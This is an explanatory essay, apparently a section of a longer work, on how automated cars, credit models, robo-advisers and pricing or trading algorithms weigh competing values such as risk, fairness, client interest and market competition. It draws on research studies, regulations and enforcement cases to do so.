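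The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If any paths are below this limit, the car must choose among them. With a limit of 500 per billion for any one person, it could not pass close, and with a limit of 100 it would have to stay behind. If no path is below the limit, the planner ignores time and comfort and minimises only the risk cost. This avoids the fault in aircraft collision-avoidance systems, whose ban on advisories near the ground applies even if a collision is certain.

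The limit can't be zero, since the car would then never move, but Geisslinger and colleagues don't give a value. They argue that society should decide both the limit and the weights. They suggest the safety of human drivers as a starting point, though people will probably demand considerably more safety from a machine.

### Rulebooks

A different approach is to rank rules without weighting them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that nuTonomy developed for its self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook scores a path by how badly the path violates it. A speed rule, for instance, can count the seconds that a car spends above 45 km/h. If the rule recorded only whether the car had ever exceeded the limit, a car that had already done so could not improve its score by slowing down. For collisions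 with people, the score can be the energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting somebody will at least brake.

The rules are partially ordered, so some rank above others and some pairs have no ranking. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more than the other path does, there is a higher-ranking rule that it violates less. If every rule has its own rank, this is ordinary strict priority.

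Suppose a parked van blocks an automated car's lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane marking to leave more room. The highest rule is to avoid getting stuck. Two lower rules, not ranked against each other, are to stay in the lane and to keep a safe distance from obstacles. Either way of passing is then better than stopping, but neither is better than the other. If the developers rank lane-keeping higher, the car squeezes past, and if they rank distance higher, it crosses the marking. Censi and colleagues obtained both results with the planning software for their test car, a Renault Zoe. They advise leaving the order open wherever the choice doesn't matter and adding rankings where it does.

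In another experiment, the researchers made the software respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards the car. At 9.5 metres per second, with braking limited to 3.5 metres per second per second, the car needed 12.9 metres to stop, so it was bound to hit one of them. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more time to brake. When collisions that would be its fault ranked as worse than others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side of the road.

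The second rulebook made the car hit harder in order to avoid blame. There is a case for this, because people who keep to their own lane should be able to rely on others not to swerve into them. But strict priority puts no limit on how much harder the collision may be. It would have the car cause a death without fault to avoid causing a bruise with fault, which serves the manufacturer's legal interests better than the public's. Developers can soften this by giving two rules the same rank and combining them in a weighted sum, but they then have to set an exchange rate between the two, which strict ranking avoids.

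German law ranks life above property and forbids one way of ranking passengers against other people, but it leaves open whether reducing the number of victims matters more than protecting people who were not in danger. nuTonomy's developers resolve ambiguities in a rulebook until the software has a complete order to follow, and a manufacturer in Germany would have to do the same for the gaps in the law. Censi and colleagues think that regulators rather than engineers should make such choices about safety and liability, after public debate.

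A short list of values can require many detailed rules. In 2019 nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. The developers estimated that covering all driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, arranged in about a dozen priority groups.

### Caution on German roads

The German regulation, as amended in May 2026, gives the highest priority to the safety of all road users, bystanders and passengers. It requires a car to keep an appropriate distance from the vehicle in front at every speed, and to avoid collisions by emergency braking, or by swerving if the swerve endangers nobody. It does not set a maximum acceptable risk or specify how long a car should wait before overtaking a cyclist or joining a busy road.

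The regulation sets few numerical limits, but one is that vehicles carrying standing or unbelted passengers may not normally accelerate by more than 2.4 metres per second per second. If this also covers braking, as seems likely, a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h needs 14.5 metres to stop, compared with 5 metres if it brakes at 7 metres per second per second. Braking gently protects the standing passengers but increases the risk to a child who runs out in front. The regulation allows a vehicle to exceed the limit depending on the danger to each group, but it gives no method for comparing those dangers. A shuttle can reduce the conflict by driving more slowly, which makes every journey longer.

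Few cars yet have to follow these rules. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, manufacturers have not introduced automated cars in significant numbers. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for systems that let drivers stop watching the road in some conditions, but both announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand. Driverless cars may operate only in areas that the authorities have approved. Many German cities are testing them in public transport, and some manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis in 2026. So far, EU-level approval of driverless vehicles is available only for small series of up to 1,500.

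It is hard to tell from German roads whether automated cars meet the ethics commission's main condition for licensing them, which is that they cause less harm than human drivers. Suppose human drivers cause one death in every 200 million kilometres. A fleet would have to drive about 600 million kilometres without causing a death before anyone could conclude with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving 100,000 kilometres a year, would take four years to cover that distance. Minor collisions provide evidence much sooner because they are more common, but they are an imperfect proxy for deaths. A cautious car that brakes suddenly might have more rear-end collisions than a human driver and still kill fewer people.

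A lower death toll can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. If automated cars reduced deaths among car occupants from 100 to 50 but raised deaths among cyclists from 20 to 30, total deaths would fall by a third. The cars would satisfy the licensing condition, but not the commission's requirement that programming to reduce the number of victims should lower everyone's risk equally. Regulators would need separate figures for each group of road users, and the distance each group travels, to detect this.

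## Lending: repayment, access to credit and equal treatment

Like automated cars, credit models can benefit people overall while treating some groups worse than others. A credit model is software that estimates how likely an applicant is to default, or fall seriously behind on repayments. Lenders use the estimate to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. Lenders want to be repaid, applicants want access to credit, and many countries forbid lenders to discriminate by race or sex.

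*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) notes that US lenders have been subject to such a law for nearly 50 years and have used algorithms for most of that time. The lenders' compliance programmes are therefore probably the longest-running attempt to make algorithms fair in practice.

### The profit inside a cutoff

Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $4,000 on one that ends in default. If *p* is the applicant's probability of default:

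Expected profit = (1 − *p*) × $1,000 − *p* × $4,000

This is zero when *p* is 20%, so the lender should approve applicants below 20% and refuse those above it. With a gain of *G* on a repaid loan and a loss of *L* on a default, the cutoff is *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). At a 20% cutoff, the lender is willing to refuse four people who would have repaid in order to avoid one default. If a default cost $10,000, the cutoff would fall to 9%, and the lender would be willing to refuse ten.

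The exchange rate between defaults and good customers also depends on what the model predicts. Many US lenders have required a credit score of at least 620 for their better interest rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) examines data in which that score corresponds to an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account in the next 18 to 24 months. A lender who breaks even on borrowers with that score treats one such default as equal to 82 ÷ 18, or about 4.6, good customers. But the chance of default on any one new loan is only about 2%, and by that measure the same lender treats one default as equal to about 49 repaid loans.

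When the lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid, its formula counts only the $1,000 of lost profit. The applicant may also lose money, for instance by having to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. If that loss is $500, adding it to the formula raises the cutoff from 20% to 27%. Defaults also harm borrowers, and counting that harm would lower the cutoff again, but the lender has no commercial reason to include either harm.

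### What equal treatment could mean

Leaving race and sex out of a model does little to ensure equal treatment, because other data, such as an applicant's address, can reveal them. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that compare a model's results across groups.

Equal approval rates, or demographic parity, means the lender approves the same share of applicants in each group. Equal error rates, or equalized odds, means the lender refuses the same share of good borrowers (those who would repay) in each group and approves the same share of those who would default. Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker version, equal opportunity, which applies only to good borrowers.

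Another approach is to require that a score be calibrated, meaning that people with the same score default equally often, whichever group they belong to. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, also defines a version for yes-or-no decisions, called predictive parity, which requires that the people a model flags as high risk default at the same rate in each group.

Here is an invented lender that refuses everyone its model flags:

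| | Group with more defaults | Group with fewer defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would default | 200 | 100 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 160 | 80 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 40 | 20 |
| Share of those refused who would have defaulted | 80% | 80% |
| Share of defaulters whom the model misses | 20% | 20% |
| Share of good borrowers refused | **5%** | **2.2%** |
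| Approval rate | **80%** | **90%** |

Refused applicants would have been equally likely to default in both groups, and the model approves the same share of would-be defaulters in each. But applicants who would repay are more than twice as likely to be refused if they are in the first group.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova shows that this gap follows from the other numbers. Suppose a group has *N* applicants, of whom a share *p* would default, and the model misses a share *m* of the defaulters. It then correctly flags *pN*(1 − *m*) people. If a share *v* of everyone it flags would default, the number of good borrowers it flags is *pN*(1 − *m*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v*. Dividing by the number of good borrowers, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives:

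Share of good borrowers refused = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For the first group this is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. For the second it is 0.111 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 2.2%. If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the share of good borrowers refused must differ, except in the trivial cases where the model never flags a good borrower or never flags a defaulter.

The lender can equalise any one of these figures by letting another differ between the groups. To refuse only 2.2% of good borrowers in the first group while keeping *v* at 80%, it would have to miss 64% of the defaulters there. Or it could refuse 25 more good borrowers in the second group, raising their refusal rate to 5%, but then only 64% of the people it refused in that group would have defaulted, and nobody in the first group would be better off.

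A rule requiring equal approval rates can create a similar incentive to refuse more people in one group instead of approving more in the other. Suppose, as before, that the lender earns $1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses $4,000 on each default, and can't tell which of the people it refused are most likely to repay. Approving 100 of them at random in the first group would raise that group's approval rate to 90%, but 80 would default and the lender would lose $300,000. Refusing 100 approved applicants at random in the second group instead would cost it only about $89,000, so a lender that cared only about profit would refuse them. A better credit score would make it cheaper to lend more to the first group, but a rule that requires only equal rates doesn't specify how to reach them.

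Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct, because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, so equally accurate ratings had to produce different error rates.

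### Choosing between the measures

The conflict leaves lenders and regulators to decide which equality matters most. The case for equal approval rates is that groups may default at different rates because of past discrimination. A family kept out of home ownership, for example, has less to fall back on. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy this measure by approving good borrowers in one group and picking people carelessly in another. When groups repay at different rates, the measure would also rule out a perfect model, which would approve everyone who was going to repay and nobody else.

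They prefer equal opportunity partly because of its incentives. If a lender can't predict well which members of a small group will repay, a rule that maximises profit may exclude most of that group. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve the same share of good borrowers in that group as in others, including some risky applicants it can't tell apart from them. The lender bears the losses from those risky loans, so it has a reason to collect better data.

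Calibration suits lenders, who lose money if a score understates risk for some applicants. But it is a weak protection, because a calibrated score can still be crude. If a lender scored everyone in a neighbourhood by the neighbourhood's average default rate, the scores could be accurate on average for every group and still shut out all the reliable borrowers in poor districts.

None of these measures can show why a model treats groups differently. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with identical statistics. In one, the score uses a characteristic such as the languages an applicant speaks at home, which helps predict repayment only because it reveals the applicant's group. In the other, the score uses income, which directly affects whether people can repay. Most people would object more to the first, but no test based only on scores, groups and defaults can distinguish the two cases.

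A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate how many good borrowers it turned away. Default records can also be a biased proxy for creditworthiness, as healthcare spending records have been for medical need.

### What each rule costs the lender

Hardt and colleagues estimated how much profit a lender would keep under each rule. They used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 for Asian, white, Hispanic and black Americans, and assumed a lender breaks even on people with an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account.

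| Rule | Share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cutoff for each group | 100% |
| Same cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

Ignoring race costs the lender almost nothing, but among people who would not default, it leaves black people much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Equal opportunity removes that gap and reduces profit by 7.2%, less than a quarter of the loss from equal approval rates. Equalized odds is expensive because the score predicts default less accurately for some groups, and the lender must judge every group as inaccurately as the group that is hardest to predict. Equalized odds also requires a lottery for people with middling scores, so two applicants of the same race with the same score could get different decisions.

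These percentages rest on simplified assumptions, including that the lender offers everyone the same terms. A real lender could charge riskier borrowers more. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) also criticises the study for testing only one way of adjusting a model and giving limited evidence on how the measures compare. Every rule in the table except the single cutoff requires a different cutoff for each race, which US law generally treats as discrimination.

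A lender could also weigh equality against profit instead of requiring it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) describes subtracting a penalty from profit for any gap between groups. With a penalty of $50,000 per percentage point, the lender would narrow the gap as long as closing the next point cost less than $50,000 in profit. With no penalty it would maximise profit, and as the penalty grew it would approach exact equality.

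### When a fairness rule harms borrowers

Approving more people is not always a kindness to them. Liu and colleagues modelled what happens to borrowers' credit scores after a loan. They assumed that repaying raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. The expected change is positive if the borrower's chance of default is below one in three:

| Chance of default | Expected change in credit score | Lender's expected profit, if it gains $1,000 or loses $4,000 |
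|---|---|---|
| 15% | +41 | +$250 |
| 25% | +19 | −$250 |
| 40% | −15 | −$1,000 |

A lender with these costs refuses anyone with more than a 20% chance of default, including some people whom a loan would probably help. A fairness rule that made it lend to people with a 25% chance of default would benefit them at the lender's expense. If the rule made it lend to people with a 40% chance, both the lender and those borrowers would lose on average.

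The researchers tested this on the black and white borrowers in the 2003 data. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered black borrowers' average score. Black people made up 18% of the modelled population, so for every 10,000 applicants, raising their approval rate by one percentage point added only 18 loans, while lowering the white rate by one point removed 82. The lender therefore met the rule mostly by lending more to black applicants, including many who were likely to default. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the lender was stricter with everyone, and equal approval rates did not lower black borrowers' average score.

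Equal opportunity did not lower black borrowers' average score in either case. But Liu and colleagues prove that it can in other circumstances. They also prove that it can lead a lender to approve fewer people from a disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximized profit. No single fairness measure is always better for the people it is meant to protect.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that repayment raises a credit score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. If default lowered it by only 100, borrowers with up to about a 43% chance of default would gain on average, and a fairness rule could extend lending to riskier applicants before it hurt them. A credit score is also only a proxy for a borrower's welfare. A loan to repair a car may help somebody keep a job, even if they later default. The model also assumes that refused applicants lose nothing. If the scores underestimate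 a group's ability to repay, a fairness rule is more likely to help, because the lender was refusing too many of its members.

Liu and colleagues suggest another approach: maximising the disadvantaged group's average score while capping the lender's loss of profit at a fixed amount. This is aimed directly at what the fairness rule was supposed to achieve, but it needs an accurate prediction of how loans affect people, which is harder to obtain than a prediction of default.

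### Searching for a less discriminatory model

US lenders usually look for a different model that predicts default about as well and produces smaller gaps between racial groups, rather than setting separate cutoffs by race. This practice comes from the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful because of its effects. If a model disproportionately excludes a protected group, the lender must show that the model serves a legitimate business need. Even then, the lender must replace it if a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

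A common test for a disproportionate effect is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. For the invented lender it is 80 ÷ 90 = 0.89. Some testers look for an alternative whenever the ratio is below 0.9, while others use 0.8, so this lender would have to look for one under the 0.9 threshold but not under 0.8.

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders do this. Most of those who described a method used "drop-one" analysis, in which they removed one variable at a time, retrained the model, and checked whether the gap had narrowed. Several interviewees considered this useless for modern models, in which hundreds of variables may carry the same information. A few lenders built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

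Other lenders would accept no loss of performance. One interviewee said that modellers called a change of 0.000001 in their accuracy measure meaningful. Another asked why a lender that lets a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it can't accept a similar loss to reduce discrimination. This is a good question, because the lender already tolerates that much loss before it considers retraining worth the expense. One possible answer is that the two losses add up, since a fairer model that starts out 2% worse will also deteriorate.

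Regulators never settled how effective a less discriminatory alternative must be. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) describes official guidance that required an alternative to be "equally effective" in some documents and only "approximately" so in others. It also cites cases against the car-finance companies Honda and Toyota, in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed alternatives that would have cost the lenders interest revenue. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists thresholds that lenders use in practice. Some accept a loss of one or two percentage points, some accept anything within the existing model's margin of error, and some accept any model that outperforms the one they used before.

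The ban on treating people differently by race makes the search harder. Many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build models. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see what was wrong with it. Another institution limits how many times its modellers can run an automatic bias check, because they might work out applicants' race from the results. For most loans other than mortgages, the lender doesn't have data on race and estimates it from surnames and addresses.

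### The Upstart impasse

The most detailed public account of such a search concerns Upstart, an American company whose models use information about applicants' education to help approve and price personal loans for banks and investors. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this penalised graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the finding, but reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model.

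Upstart had already switched from grouping colleges by their students' average test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial minority. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for colleges of that kind, the model treats them as earning 10% more than the average for all colleges.

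Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) reports no evidence that individual variables acted as close substitutes for race or sex. But the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate, and the monitor found an alternative that would probably have narrowed the gap with an acceptable loss of accuracy. Upstart adopted most of the monitor's recommendations on testing, but they disagreed on how much less accurate an alternative may be.

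Suppose the existing model scores 80 on some measure of accuracy, with its true performance probably between 79 and 81, and an alternative scores 79.5. The monitor would accept the alternative because its score falls within the existing model's likely range. Upstart would compare the two models directly. Both make predictions about the same borrowers, so luck affects them in much the same way, and the difference might be known to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, which would make the alternative definitely worse.

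Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out which model is more accurate, but the monitor argued that a real difference may still be too small to matter. In the monitor's tests, the alternative model was practically indistinguishable from the existing one at predicting default, although Upstart's models also predict early repayment, which affects investors' returns. Upstart argued that it depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy, so it might lose funding over a drop in accuracy that a bank could absorb.

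The monitor warned that if an alternative must match the existing model exactly, lenders will "rarely if ever" adopt one. Developers choose the existing model because it scores highest on a particular measure, so almost any alternative will score lower on that measure. Requiring no loss gives accuracy strict priority over equal treatment. The monitor conceded that a court might still side with Upstart.

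Upstart offered its own method for finding alternatives and said the method could substantially reduce the gap, but the monitor did not verify this. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* quotes the company as calling such gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities". That may be true, but it is not a reason for a lender to reject a model that would narrow the gaps.

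### Language models as underwriters

A general-purpose language model can also read a loan application and recommend a decision, without anyone setting a cutoff. A lender can test such a model by submitting the same application many times and changing only the applicant's race and credit score. Suppose the model recommends approval half the time for a white applicant with a score of 620, but a Black applicant needs a score of 660 for the same chance. The model then treats the difference in race as equivalent to 40 points of credit score, although no designer chose that trade-off.

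Changing the model or the wording of its instructions might change the rate, so the lender would have to repeat the test after either change. The test would also miss a model that ignores an applicant's stated race but relies on details that differ between racial groups, such as an address.

### The rules in late 2026

US lenders have less legal reason to search for alternatives since the CFPB published a rule on 22 April 2026 that removes disparate impact from its equal credit regulation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, which the bureau reads as covering reasons, not effects, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). A neutral criterion now breaches the rule only if a lender designs or applies it as a substitute for a protected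 characteristic, intending to help or harm a group.

The CFPB also argues that judging lenders by results may push them to balance approvals by race, which could be unconstitutional. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Significantly Revises Equal Credit Opportunity Act Rule, Regulation B*, the bureau expects lenders to develop new products more freely if they don't have to worry about unintended effects. Critics reply that lenders may stop checking whom their models exclude.

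Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), which welcomes the rule, notes that it took effect on 21 July but does not change state laws or the Fair Housing Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Act covers disparate impact, so mortgage lenders can still be liable for it. The rule matters most for credit cards, car loans and unsecured personal loans, including the kind Upstart arranges.

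Courts may not accept the bureau's reading. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the credit law covers disparate impact, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2026) mentions a recent case in which a federal appeals court let a disparate impact suit against a credit union proceed.

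On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the changes. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) sets out their argument that discrimination persists in disguised forms, and that the old rule banned only practices with no legitimate business justification. The groups also cite figures showing that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. These figures are evidence of unequal treatment, but they come from the mortgage market, where the new rule changes least.

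The old duty did not require lenders to give up much, and one lawyer told Black and colleagues that lenders did not have to make unprofitable decisions. The duty mainly made them look for alternatives, some of which may have cost almost nothing. Interviewees said they looked mainly because government examiners inspected their work, and much less because they feared lawsuits. One said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". If that is typical, lenders outside the mortgage market will probably look for alternatives less, even if private lawsuits remain possible.

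The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers must check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. Lenders must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it, and applicants can ask for an explanation of a decision. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

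The Act also lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, whereas many American lenders hide such data from their modellers. But it does not specify which of the measures of equal treatment to use or how much accuracy a lender should give up. The invented lender that refuses 5% of good borrowers in one group and 2.2% in another would have to look for this gap, record it, and then decide for itself whether it was too large.

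## Investment advice and trading: the client's interest and a fair market

An automated investment adviser, or robo-adviser, picks a mix of investments for a client and adjusts it as markets move. It should serve the client's interest, which means earning a good return without taking more risk than the client wants. Trading software usually serves only the firm that runs it, and other investors depend on competition and regulators for fair prices.

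### A number for prudence

A common rule for encoding prudence scores each portfolio as follows:

Score = expected return − ½ × *A* × variance

Here *A* is the client's risk aversion. Variance is the square of volatility, which measures how widely returns swing around their average.

| | Bolder portfolio | Cautious portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 7% | 4% |
| Volatility | 15% | 5% |
| Variance | 2.25% | 0.25% |
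| Score if risk aversion is 2 | **4.75%** | 3.75% |
| Score if risk aversion is 6 | 0.25% | **3.25%** |

The score is the guaranteed return that the client should value as much as the portfolio. The two portfolios tie at a risk aversion of 3, where three extra points of return just make up for two extra points of variance. The units matter, as they do with minutes and hours in the route planner. A programmer who entered 7 and 15 instead of 0.07 and 0.15 would make the penalty for risk a hundred times too large.

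Variance is an imperfect measure of danger because it counts unexpected gains as much as unexpected losses. Finding *A* is a bigger problem, since few clients could state their own value for it.

### From questionnaire to portfolio

A questionnaire can estimate risk aversion by offering choices. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 16% or lose 4%. Its expected return is 6% and its volatility is 10%, so its score is 6% − *A* × 0.5%. A client who prefers it to a guaranteed 4% has a risk aversion below 4. If the same client prefers a guaranteed 5% to the investment, their risk aversion is between 2 and 4, and more questions can narrow the range.

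*Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) describes a more general version. The software keeps every formula for the client's preferences that fits the answers so far, picks one, and uses past returns to find the portfolio that scores best on it. *A Robo-Advisor System* (2024) tried a questionnaire of paired choices on three people and found clearly different levels of risk aversion, which fitted their personal characteristics. One was more risk-averse when returns were low, and another was risk-averse only when returns were high, patterns that a single value of *A* can't represent.

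Three people are too few to show that such questionnaires are reliable, and there is evidence that those in common use are not. *Robo-advising* (2019) cites research in which different questionnaires gave the same investor risk scores that correlated poorly. Such disagreements can have large effects. If a client divides their money between the bolder portfolio and a safe account paying 3%, the rule's best share for the portfolio is:

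Share = (7% − 3%) ÷ (*A* × 2.25%)

This is 89% if risk aversion is 2 and 44% if it is 4, so doubling the estimate halves the money at risk.

*Robo-advising* proposes learning risk aversion from portfolio choices instead. The software sometimes asks investors to choose for themselves as markets change, but answering takes effort, so it has to estimate when an answer would be useful enough to justify asking. Choices can also be misleading. An investor who sells everything in a crash may be very risk-averse, or may be making the kind of mistake an adviser is meant to prevent.

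### The cash in Schwab's portfolios

Even a perfect estimate of a client's risk aversion doesn't protect the client if the adviser also serves somebody else's interests. In June 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab over the cash in their robo-adviser's portfolios. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients from 2015 to 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held. Schwab's own data showed that, under most market conditions, holding this cash would earn clients less for the same risk.

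Schwab moved the cash to an affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount of cash was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, including a $135 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

Suppose the best portfolio for a client with $100,000 includes $10,000 of short-term government bonds paying 4%. The firm instead puts that $10,000 in its own bank at 1%. The risk is about the same, but the client loses $300 a year, as much as an open fee of 0.3% on the whole portfolio would cost. The bank gains $300 a year if it can lend the money at 4%.

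A firm could get this result by adding its own revenue to the objective function. It could also leave the objective alone and require a minimum share of cash, and an engineer who read the formula would then find only the client's interest in it. The client would have trouble noticing either method, because holding cash looks prudent. A better check than reading the formula is to run the software with and without the minimum and compare returns at equal risk.

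Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* defends the product as a way for investors to avoid an advisory fee by letting the firm hold some of their money in cash. Some clients might reasonably accept that bargain, but they need to know what the cash costs them, and Schwab had advertised no hidden fees. The SEC's case was about what Schwab told clients, and the settlement did not ban the cash. The product is still designed to earn the firm revenue, but Schwab now discloses that it earns income from the cash and that holding cash lowers performance under certain market conditions.

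US law generally allows this. Investment advisers must act in the client's best interest, and must either eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Since 2020 a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, has forbidden brokers to put their own interests ahead of a retail customer's when they recommend investments. In 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule for software. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise any conflict that put their interests ahead of investors', even if they had disclosed it. Firms objected that the rule would cover tools as simple as a spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025.

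### Software that learns to keep prices high

Software that sets prices or trades for a firm often encodes profit as its only value. Competition is supposed to make this harmless, since a seller who charges too much loses customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether programs that learn by trial and error would keep competing.

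They simulated two sellers of similar products that cost $1 to make. Competing sellers would charge about $1.47, and a monopolist about $1.93. In each period, each program chose one of 15 prices, knowing only the two prices from the period before. It kept a table estimating the long-run profit from every price in each of the 225 possible situations, and updated one entry at a time. This method is called Q-learning:

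New estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × ( profit now + *δ* × best estimate for next situation )

In the main experiment, the learning rate *α* was 0.15 and the weight on the future *δ* was 0.95. With an old estimate of 5, earnings of 0.3 and a best estimate of 6 for the next situation, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

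On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit, two sellers reached 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%. The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other for one period. The other cut its price too, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The undercutting lost money in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude by punishing price cuts. As further evidence, two sellers reached only 16% when *δ* was 0.35, which made future punishment matter less.

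Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market. They found the same high prices and the same response to undercutting, but in 94% of pairs the rival cut its price even when they forced a program to raise its own. In nine out of ten pairs, every possible starting combination of prices led back to the same price or cycle, so high prices would have returned after any disturbance.

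They also calculated the most profitable plan for each program against its partner's fixed strategy. This plan would have raised profits by 17.5% on average, or by 10.4% in a small group trained under conditions closer to the original. The programs could have gained from well-planned undercutting, but they had stopped experimenting before they found a way to do it.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated the idea that prices were only drifting back to a resting point, and pointed out that after a small price cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which is consistent with punishment. But prices set from a table of 225 separate situations needn't return smoothly, and punishing a rival for raising its price would make little sense as a way to keep prices high. The newer explanation is more convincing, although customers pay too much under either.

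It is less clear how soon this could happen in a real market. With typical settings, learning took about 850,000 periods, or eight years if prices change every five minutes. Firms could train the programs in simulation first, but most of the coordination works only between programs that trained together. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit figure fell from 85% to about 20%. The figure then recovered most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

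Evidence is mixed on whether more advanced pricing algorithms are more prone to collude. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that a more advanced type learned to collude much faster in some runs, but also cites evidence that collusion among German petrol stations took a couple of years to develop. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) cites research in which more advanced algorithms outperformed Q-learning without colluding.

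### Traders that hold back

In financial markets, collusion can mean trading less. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by $1:

| | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 each | $6.67 | $11,111 each |
| Both hold back | 2,500 each | $5.00 | $12,500 each |
| One breaks ranks | 3,750 and 2,500 | $6.25 | $14,063 and $9,375 |

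Both traders earn more if they both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more. Holding back also leaves the price further from the share's true value, which makes it a worse guide for everyone else.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put two Q-learning traders in a simulated market with investors who ignored news, others who traded at random, and a market maker who set prices. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, the programs' profits were about 10% higher than under competition, about three-quarters of the way to those of a perfect cartel. Each program placed modest orders as long as the last price was consistent with the other doing the same. After an unusually large price move, both traded aggressively for about two rounds. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory,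 the extra profit disappeared.

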